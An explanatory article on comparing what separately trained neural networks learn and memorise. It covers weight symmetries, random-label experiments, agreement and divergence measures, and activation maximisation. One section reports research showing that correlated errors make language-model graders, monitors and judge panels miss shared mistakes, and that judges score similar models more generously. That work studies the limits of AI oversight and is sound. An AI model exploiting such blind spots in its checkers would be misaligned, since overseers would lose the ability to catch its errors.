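# Measuring the similarity of what separately trained neural networks have learned and memorised

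## Learning, memorising and why trained networks are hard to compare

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights using examples. Two networks trained separately on the same examples almost always end up with different weights, though their accuracy is often nearly the same. Similar accuracy does not establish that they have learned the same thing, and researchers have built many measures that each answer part of that question. The answer matters to anyone who studies one trained network and hopes the findings apply to others.

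### Training in brief

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each class. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

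The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Its gradient shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly on its own. Training by stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. A network generalises if it also does well on a test set, a set of examples not used in training.

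A network's predictive function maps every possible input to an output. The loss constrains that function only at the training examples.

### Same function, different weights

The obvious way to compare two networks is to line up their weights and subtract. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show why this fails. Let its output be

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) + 1 · ReLU(4 − 2x).

In a network with two hidden units, suppose the first has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 3, and the second has −2, 4 and 1. Written as a list, the network is (1, 0, 3, −2, 4, 1). Swapping the two units, along with their weights and biases, changes the list to (−2, 4, 1, 1, 0, 3). The network still computes the same function, because the output adds up the units' contributions and the order of addition doesn't matter. But all six entries differ, and the cosine similarity of the two lists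 (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is about 0.06, so comparing the weights directly makes the two networks look unrelated even though they agree on every input.

Averaging the lists makes things worse. At x = 4 both networks output 12, while the network halfway between them outputs 0.

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, never changes the network's output, so a layer of h units has h! equivalent arrangements. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes both this symmetry and a second one, found in ReLU networks. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any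 positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. For example, the first unit above could equally have weights 10, 0 and 0.3.

Ainsworth and colleagues undid some of this by searching for the reordering that best lines up one network's units with another's. They could then move in a straight line between the weights of two image classifiers, trained independently on a small dataset, without the loss rising. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the loss still rose. Reordering removes a large difference that comes only from how units are numbered, but it does not make weights a reliable way to compare networks in general.

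### What differs between two runs

The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs may also differ in architecture (the number, size and type of layers), in training data, and in settings such as the size of each step. If several of these change at once, it is unclear which one caused a difference between the trained networks. A sound comparison changes one factor, holds the rest fixed, and uses several seeds for each version, so that chance variation between runs is not mistaken for an effect of the change.

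Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, did this for image generators, scoring each with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a set of generated images matches real ones. When every random choice varied, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 around a mean of about 35. Varying only the random noise that this kind of training adds at each step gave a standard deviation of 0.34, varying only the starting weights gave 0.29, and varying only the data order gave 0.22. If the three effects were independent, their variances would add, giving a total standard deviation of 0.50, so the effects overlap.

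As a control, they retrained 24 networks with every random choice held fixed, leaving only tiny differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its arithmetic. The weights still typically drifted apart by 5 to 6 per cent of their overall size, but this barely affected the scores, whose spread fell to 0.047.

In language models, too, varying either source of randomness alone produces most of the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for models with 300 million parameters, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. With five runs per condition, these figures are too close to rank.

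A new seed can also change the contents of the training sequences. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released language models at five sizes, with ten seeds each. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes both the sequences and their order. This amounts to a difference in training data when comparing which passages two models memorised.

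### Random labels

A network that scores perfectly on its training examples may have learned patterns that also apply to new examples, or it may have only memorised the training labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every training label with a random one. One frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. Nothing in a picture predicts its new label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them.

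The networks fitted random labels easily. One with 1.65 million weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images with either true or random labels. Its accuracy on test images was about 86 per cent after training on true labels and 9.8 per cent after training on random ones, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Fitting the random labels required no change of settings and only modestly longer training. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, training accuracy with random labels reached 95 per cent.

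This undercut a natural explanation of why networks generalise, namely that they are in effect too simple to fit arbitrary data. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) spells out the inference, a simple class of models would have shown the damage as errors on the training set. Rough arithmetic suggests how much room there was. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes come to about 166,000 bits, a tenth of a bit per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that language models of the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. (Image classifiers may have a different limit, but the gap is wide.)

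Although networks can memorise everything, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that they do not do so with real data. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded which examples it got right. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as one would expect if some fit a common pattern and others do not. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce.

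They then trained networks with between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set and fell as it went on to fit the random labels, so the network learned simple patterns before it memorised noise. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little harm to accuracy on real data. This is further reason to think that learning and memorising are at least partly separable.

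Morris and colleagues describe language models memorising until their capacity fills and only then starting to generalise. This and Arpit and colleagues' finding can both be true, even though the order sounds reversed, because Morris and colleagues increased the amount of training data from one model to the next, while Arpit and colleagues followed single runs through time.

Learning, in the narrow sense these experiments suggest, means picking up a pattern that training examples share and that carries over to new inputs. Memorising means fitting an example without such a pattern. The field has no agreed definition. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory ones, and proposed that pattern learning and memorising together make up training. The experiments with partly random labels support this view. Zhang and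 colleagues found that networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, while accuracy on test images declined only gradually as the share of random labels grew, so the same weights held both the pattern and the exceptions.

Even with fully random labels, a network does more than memorise. The labels have no link to the images, but the images still share edges, textures and colours that the network can learn. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the weights come to align with the main directions in which the images vary, and that this can speed up later training on fresh images.

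### What there is to compare

Since weights can't be compared directly, four things remain to compare. The most accessible is the predictions both networks make on the same probe set, a fixed collection of inputs. Another is their representations, the vectors of activations that a layer produces for the probe set. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of both kinds of measure, calls each a partial view. In the two-unit network, the hidden activations at x = 1 are (1, 2) before the swap and (2, 1) after it, so a useful measure of representations has to treat these as the same.

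Mechanisms are the computations that turn an input into an output. Two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, and two networks with matching outputs may also compute them differently. The last thing to compare is which training examples each network memorised.

That last comparison is easy to confuse with the first.

### The same examples memorised, different behaviour elsewhere

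Two networks that have memorised exactly the same training examples need not be the same kind of network or treat a new input alike. The smallest case can be worked out by hand.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks on one image, a handwritten 7, with the task of reproducing their input. Take a network with a single layer, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W. Call the training image x̂. Training pushes W until Wx̂ = x̂, and for the squared error each step changes W by a multiple of (Wx̂ − x̂)x̂ᵀ. Apply that change to an image x at right angles to x̂ and the result is zero, because x̂ᵀx = 0. Training therefore never alters what the network does to such an image. The final function is

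f(x) = x∥ + W₀x⊥,

where x∥ is the part of x that lies along the training image, x⊥ is the rest, and W₀ is the random starting matrix. Two seeds give two networks that both reproduce the 7 perfectly. On an image unlike the 7, each outputs its own random noise.

In larger networks, the output that replaces the noise depends on the architecture. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, copied new images fairly accurately when they had up to five layers. With 20 layers they produced a 7 whatever the input, although the shallower and deeper networks had all fitted the one training example.

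Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, ran the test at a more realistic size. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, varying only the starting weights. By the end, all 20 gave the same answers on the 50,000 training images, as networks that confidently fit the same labels must. On the test images, where agreement was not guaranteed, the networks grew more confident as training went on but also disagreed with one another more. Another 20 networks, trained with true labels, disagreed little on either set.

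Attri and Guth say that across different starting weights, the predicted label for a test image was uniformly spread over the ten classes, though they do not show those data. Their published curves show slightly less disagreement than that. When random pixels replaced the photographs, disagreement on new inputs came close to that of 20 independent guessers. With real photographs and random labels, it stayed below that level, which would be consistent with the networks still picking up some common structure from the images.

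So the networks in this experiment had memorised the same examples but had different predictive functions. The same distinction helps interpret what *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) means by its slogan that networks have one way to learn and many ways to memorise. Its networks had also all fitted the same random labels, so the "many ways" cannot refer to which examples they memorised.

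Two networks can agree on an ordinary test set and still behave differently on other inputs, even when both have learned a real pattern. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, two rules always gave the same answer: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or the brackets are properly nested. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind, so a probe set made of such strings would have shown almost no difference between them. On strings such as "))((", where the rules conflict, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, 28 followed the nesting rule at least nine times in ten, and 18 went by whether the first bracket was an opening one. Depth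 and weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights, had the most influence on how a network handled these strings. But changing only the starting weights or the data order could also shift a network's score on them, by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

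## Comparing predictions

Comparing predictions requires no access to weights or activations, so it works even on commercial models that outsiders can only query. But the result depends on which inputs are tested. The bracket-judging networks gave nearly identical answers on ordinary test strings and very different answers on strings where the two rules conflict.

A sound comparison takes five steps:

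1. Choose a probe set before looking at any results. It should contain inputs that neither network trained on and, where possible, inputs on which different solutions would give different answers.
2. Run both networks on the probe set and record their full output distributions, meaning the probability that each assigns to every class.
3. Compute how often the top labels match, or how far apart the distributions are.
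4. Correct for accuracy. Two accurate networks agree on most inputs simply because both are right.
5. Repeat with many pairs of networks, since a single pair may be unusual.

### Agreement and its correction for accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of the probe set on which two networks give the same top label. Suppose two networks sort images into ten classes, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of images. Both are wrong on 1 per cent, and they choose the same wrong class for one in nine of those, which adds about 0.1 percentage points. So they agree on about 81.1 per cent of images, although they have only their accuracy in common.

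Chance-corrected agreement sets that level to zero and perfect agreement to one:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two networks agree on 93 per cent of images, the corrected score is (0.93 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.63. They must then give the same wrong label to between 3 and 6.5 per cent of the images, compared with 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. If each network were right only half the time, chance agreement would be 28 per cent, and 93 per cent agreement would give a corrected score of 0.90.

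An older measure, error consistency, uses the same formula but records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare image classifiers with people. They argued that when both get nearly everything right, the few errors are the best evidence about how each one works. However, error consistency counts two networks as agreeing when one mistakes a cat for a dog and the other mistakes it for a lorry. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fixed this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). With top labels alone, CAPA is the same as the calculation above. It can also use probabilities, and observed agreement is then the chance that a label drawn from one network's output distribution matches a label drawn from the other's. Under this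 version, two identical copies of a network that spreads its probability over several labels score below 1.

A corrected score above zero doesn't prove that two networks work alike, because their errors can also overlap on inputs that are hard for any classifier, such as blurred images. The scores are also noisy, because most of the information comes from the few inputs that at least one network gets wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds confidence intervals and concludes that the gap between humans and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to detect differences between models.

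### Comparing whole distributions

Top labels discard the networks' confidence. Jensen–Shannon divergence keeps it:

divergence = entropy of the mean prediction − mean entropy of the predictions.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes split it evenly. Suppose two networks give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the same input. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 1 bit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

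| First network | Second network | Same top label? | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | No | 0.53 |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0.51, 0.49) | No | 0.0003 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.51, 0.49) | Yes | 0.27 |

The second and third pairs are examples from Goel and colleagues. Comparing only the labels counts the nearly identical predictions as a disagreement and the quite different ones as an agreement.

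The formula works for any number of networks. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) notes that, with equal weights, the divergence equals the mutual information between the prediction and the network's identity. This is how much a label drawn from the output of a randomly chosen network reveals, on average, about which network it came from.

Jensen–Shannon divergence does not correct for accuracy. When two networks predict different classes, it also increases with each network's confidence. A raw value therefore needs a baseline, such as the divergence between equally confident networks whose predicted classes are independent.

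### The same answers in training, different answers elsewhere

Attri and Guth used this divergence to compare their three groups of 20 CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on true labels, one on random labels and one on random pixels. Each network had three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. For the random-pixel group, random pixels replaced both the training and test images. After each epoch, they recorded every network's output distribution on the training and test sets.

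The rescaled divergence has a maximum of 10. Twenty fully confident networks guessing independently would score about 8.9 rather than 10, because 20 random choices rarely spread evenly over ten classes. Attri and Guth plot a reference curve for independent guessing, adjusted for the networks' actual confidence.

| Condition | Disagreement on training images after training | Disagreement on unseen images after training |
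|---|---|---|
| True labels | Almost none | Low |
| Random labels | Almost none | High, but below independent guessing |
| Random pixels | Almost none | Close to independent guessing |

The networks agree on training images partly because of the experiment's design. Training could stop before its limit of 100 epochs only if the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly and their divergence on it was at most 0.001. Comparing the finished networks only on training images would make all three groups look equally uniform and hide the difference between learning and memorising.

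The result also depends on when the networks are compared. Part-way through training, the random-label networks made different predictions even on the training images, before they converged on the labels. Comparing networks before training ends can therefore reveal differences on the training set that later disappear. The experiment used one small architecture and one dataset, so the size of the effect may differ in other networks.

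### A shared order of learning

In *Let's Agree to Agree* (2020), Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and computed, after each epoch, the share of networks that classified each image correctly. The shares clustered near 0 and 1, so at any given point in training, nearly all the networks classified an image correctly or nearly none did. If the networks had learned images independently of one another, most shares would have been close to the average accuracy.

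Averaging an image's share over all epochs shows how early the networks learn it. These averages correlated at 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s. They correlated at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another image classifier, and at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, although AlexNet made almost twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. The order also held when groups trained on different samples from the same source.

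The order in which images are learned depends on the learner as well as on the images. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether easy images come first for any learner by using AdaBoost, a method that adds up many simple classifiers. The order in which it learned CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order.

Agreement between networks also depends on the data. With shuffled labels, the networks still reached 100 per cent training accuracy but no longer learned the examples in the same order, which fits Attri and Guth's finding that such networks diverge in mid-training. Networks also shared no order when they learned to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points, even though that task has a real pattern. Networks can therefore learn a task successfully without sharing an order. On inputs from outside ImageNet, the finished networks agreed less the further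 the images were from the training photographs. They agreed most on real photographs, less on computer-generated pictures and least on random pixels.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Two networks that each have a test error of 10 per cent can disagree on anything from none of the test set, if their errors are identical, to 20 per cent of it, if their errors never overlap. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, changing only the starting weights or the data order, and found that each pair disagreed at close to its error rate. Test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found a similar match for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues' result was more surprising, since networks trained on the same data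 might be expected to agree more. It also offered a way to estimate test error without test labels.

They attribute this to calibration. Suppose 90 per cent of networks trained from different seeds label an image "cat" and 10 per cent label it "dog". Two randomly picked networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent. If the networks are well calibrated as a group, 90 per cent of images with this split are cats and the rest are dogs. A randomly picked network is then wrong on such an image with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18 per cent.

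Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the argument is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is meant to do without. They also found that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper. In their own tests, the method sometimes failed on unfamiliar data, for example when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches. Later work by Baek and colleagues, which *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) summarises, found a looser regularity, that under many such shifts agreement on the new data rises linearly with agreement on familiar data.

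*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) identifies a deeper limit, which is that disagreement tracks only the error above the minimum that noisy labels impose on even the best possible classifier. In one example, that minimum is 15 per cent. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, fitted all but 0.1 per cent of its noisy training labels and had an error of about 15.5 per cent on new data. Its predictions hardly changed from one training sample to another, so two such forests would almost always agree, including when they were wrong.

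### Shared errors in language models

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of these cases on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

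The random baseline is too low, though, because it is calculated as if every wrong option were equally tempting, and question writers usually try to make some more tempting than others. Part of the excess over this baseline may therefore come from the questions.

Differences between pairs are harder to explain that way. Among models on Hugging Face, two from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even with company and architecture held fixed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, a corrected measure of agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups.

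Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including models much newer than those on the leaderboard. They based their chance baseline on how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on each question, which accounts for wrong options that many models choose. To test whether pairs that write differently also share fewer errors, they compressed two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts together and measured how much space this saved, after adjusting for length and for which characters the replies used. Pairs with less shared structure shared fewer wrong answers, but the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Choosing groups of five models for this kind of diversity reduced wrong majority votes from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100 questions.

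Some high correlations between models' errors partly reflect how a study defines error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always gave probabilities near 50 per cent, with small independent variations, would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors. So the reported correlations don't measure how much the models' reasoning has in common.

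### When one model checks another

Developers often use one language model to grade or monitor another. A checker that works by comparing answers can expose an error only where it disagrees, so errors that both models make go unnoticed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often this happens when two models judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

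P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims, another accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, then 0.5 per cent of false claims are accepted by both, and the weaker model's disagreement exposes 90 per cent of the better one's errors. If their errors instead have a correlation of ρ = 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, 2.1 per cent are accepted by both, and disagreement exposes only 57 per cent of the better model's errors.

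In a study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. The study compared 15 models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims accepted by both fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. The share also depends on each model's own error rate, and a more diverse partner may be less accurate.

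Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With k judges and a mean error correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel of independent judges. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors are debatable. Kohli estimates that item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explains only about 7 per cent of the shortfall, or 14 per cent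 when the items are divided more finely.

Repeated votes from a single model are usually even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of Qwen3 judges on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 within panels of MiniMax judges. Averages over pairs can also understate how often every model in a group is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and reports that the share of open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions that every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times what pairwise correlations implied. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get those questions right.

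Similarity also biases the grades that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Llama scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

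Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, the models shared an error in 8 to 37 per cent of the pairs on which they accepted a common statement, and this test could certify one in 2 to 11 per cent. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

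## Comparing the inputs that each network responds to most

Choosing test images in advance requires guessing where two networks might differ. Researchers can instead generate the images from one of the networks, by finding the input that maximises one of its outputs, and then give that input to the other network. Gu and Tresp compared networks this way and based their slogan about one way to learn and many ways to memorise on the comparison.

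### Searching for an input

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, each step is

x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x,

where ε sets the step size and the gradient has one entry for every pixel value. When the unit is the output for "ship", a successful search ends with an image that the network labels a ship with near certainty.

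The image that a network's "ship" output responds to most seldom looks like a ship. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show the result of a search on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The search began with random pixels and ended with an image that the network labels a bell pepper but in which people see only fine-grained noise. Starting from a photograph brings a different problem, because a slight change to a picture of a school bus can make a network label it an ostrich. Natural pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and training does little to constrain a network's output on the rest.

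Suppose one network labels a patch of noise "ship" and another labels it "frog". Neither network's training data contained anything like the patch, and the task doesn't define a right answer for it. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence of whether the two networks learned the same thing about ships.

Researchers first tried to keep the images realistic by penalising extreme pixel values, blurring the image a little at each step, or shifting it at random. These methods improved the texture, but a search for a bell pepper could still produce several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels, which limited the search to images the generator could produce. Their generator was trained to reconstruct images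 from CaffeNet's internal features, and its results tended to get worse as the network being studied became less like CaffeNet. This is a problem for comparing two architectures, and they described building a generator that works well across architectures as an open challenge.

### The measure

Gu and Tresp use a generator that learns from the images alone, so it is not tied to the features of any classifier. Their method has five steps:

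1. Train two classifiers, f¹ and f², on the same images and labels.
2. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the same images. It consists of a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator.
3. For each class j, start from a random z and adjust it by gradient ascent to raise f¹'s output for class j on the image G(z). Call the final image xʲ.
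4. Give xʲ to f² and record both networks' output distributions.
5. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and average over the C classes:

Dist(f¹, f²) = (1/C) Σⱼ KL(f¹(xʲ) ‖ f²(xʲ)).

For two distributions P and Q over the same classes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence measures how much more surprising outcomes drawn from P are, on average, to someone who expected Q than to someone who expected P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

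Take three classes, and suppose the search for class 1 ends with an image on which the first network outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). If the second network outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the divergence is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.90) + 2 × 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.083 − 0.032 ≈ 0.05 nats.

If it instead outputs (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the first term is 0.98 ln 98, or about 4.5, and the total is about 4.4. The table adds intermediate and more extreme cases.

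| Second network's output | Divergence from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), in nats |
|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.99 |
| (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | 2.2 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 4.4 |
| (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) | 6.7 |

If the second network closely matches the first on classes 1 and 2 (scoring 0.05 on each) but contradicts it on class 3 (scoring 4.4), the average score is 1.5. The average alone doesn't show that nearly all the disagreement is on class 3.

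### The experiment

Gu and Tresp trained four classifiers on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. Two were copies of VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, trained from different seeds. The others were VGG13, which is slightly deeper, and ResNet32, a different design with connections that skip layers. They trained a matching set of four on random labels. All eight reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training sets. On test images, VGG11 was right 83.7 per cent of the time after training on true labels and about 10 per cent after training on random ones.

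Both groups used the same GAN, because randomising the labels leaves the images unchanged. The search started from 100 random points for each of the ten classes, giving 1,000 generated images per comparison, and ran for 1,000 steps. Each group's images came from its first VGG11 and were then fed to the other three networks in the group.

With true labels, the divergence was very low for all three networks. With random labels, it was high for all three, including the second VGG11, which differed from the first only in its seed. From this, the paper concluded that networks have "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize".

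Regularisation could have caused the contrast, because the true-label VGG11 was trained with weight decay and the random-label one was not. Weight decay was left out because techniques that discourage memorising can stop a network from fully fitting random labels. Gu and Tresp therefore also trained VGG11 on random labels with weight decay, and with data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). Neither changed how similar the memorising networks were to one another.

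Gu and Tresp also tried randomising only some of the labels. As the share of random labels grew, the networks became gradually less similar. They interpret this to mean that every network first learns the same simple patterns and then memorises the remaining examples in its own way.

### What the high scores show

The random-label result depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has some awkward properties. It is asymmetric, so the score depends on which network goes first. Between (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an even three-way split, the divergence is 0.99 nats in one direction and 1.98 in the other. It also has no upper limit. In the last three rows of the table, the second network gives the same wrong answer, yet the divergence triples as its confidence rises from 80 to 99.8 per cent.

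When the search succeeds and the first network gives class j a probability close to 1, the divergence is close to −ln q, where q is the probability the second network gives class j. With ten classes, a second network that spreads its probability evenly scores ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A second network that gives class j 100 per cent on half the images and 1 per cent on the other half also averages 2.3 nats. A high average may therefore mean that the second network spreads its probability over many classes or that it strongly favours a different one.

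Jensen–Shannon divergence, already defined through entropy, avoids both problems. It also equals the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two predictions from their mean. The mean gives each class at least half the probability that either network gives it, so neither divergence can exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Between the last two rows of the table, Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.63 to 0.66.

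Another weakness is that all three comparisons in each group use the same VGG11 as the reference, so if that network were unusual, it would affect all three scores. Gu and Tresp do not, for instance, compare VGG13 with ResNet32 or use either to produce the images.

Two other experiments remove these doubts for the random-label result. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio had already trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, one group with true labels and one with a shared set of random labels, and compared every pair within a group. By a correlation-based distance, the final outputs were nearly the same on training images in both groups, but on test images only the true-label networks had similar outputs. The ensembles that Attri and Guth compared show the same contrast without a reference network or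 a generator. Their random-label networks were confident when they disagreed, so uncertainty can't explain the result. Neither experiment mixed architectures, but if a new seed is enough to make memorising networks diverge, a new architecture is unlikely to bring them closer together.

It is also unclear what the result means, and more data of this kind cannot settle that. All the random-label networks had fitted the same labels. The high scores come from generated images with no assigned label, so they reflect differences in how the networks behave on new images, not in which examples they memorised. "N ways to memorise" is a fair description only if a "way" means a network's whole predictive function.

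Gu and Tresp ran the experiment to find out whether networks memorise as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. In its simplest form, such a classifier stores the training images and gives each new image the label of the closest one. Two of these classifiers with the same data and the same measure of distance would agree on every new image, even if the labels were random. The networks trained on random labels did not, so they can't all be doing this with the same measure of distance. Each might still do something similar with its own measure.

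### What the low scores show

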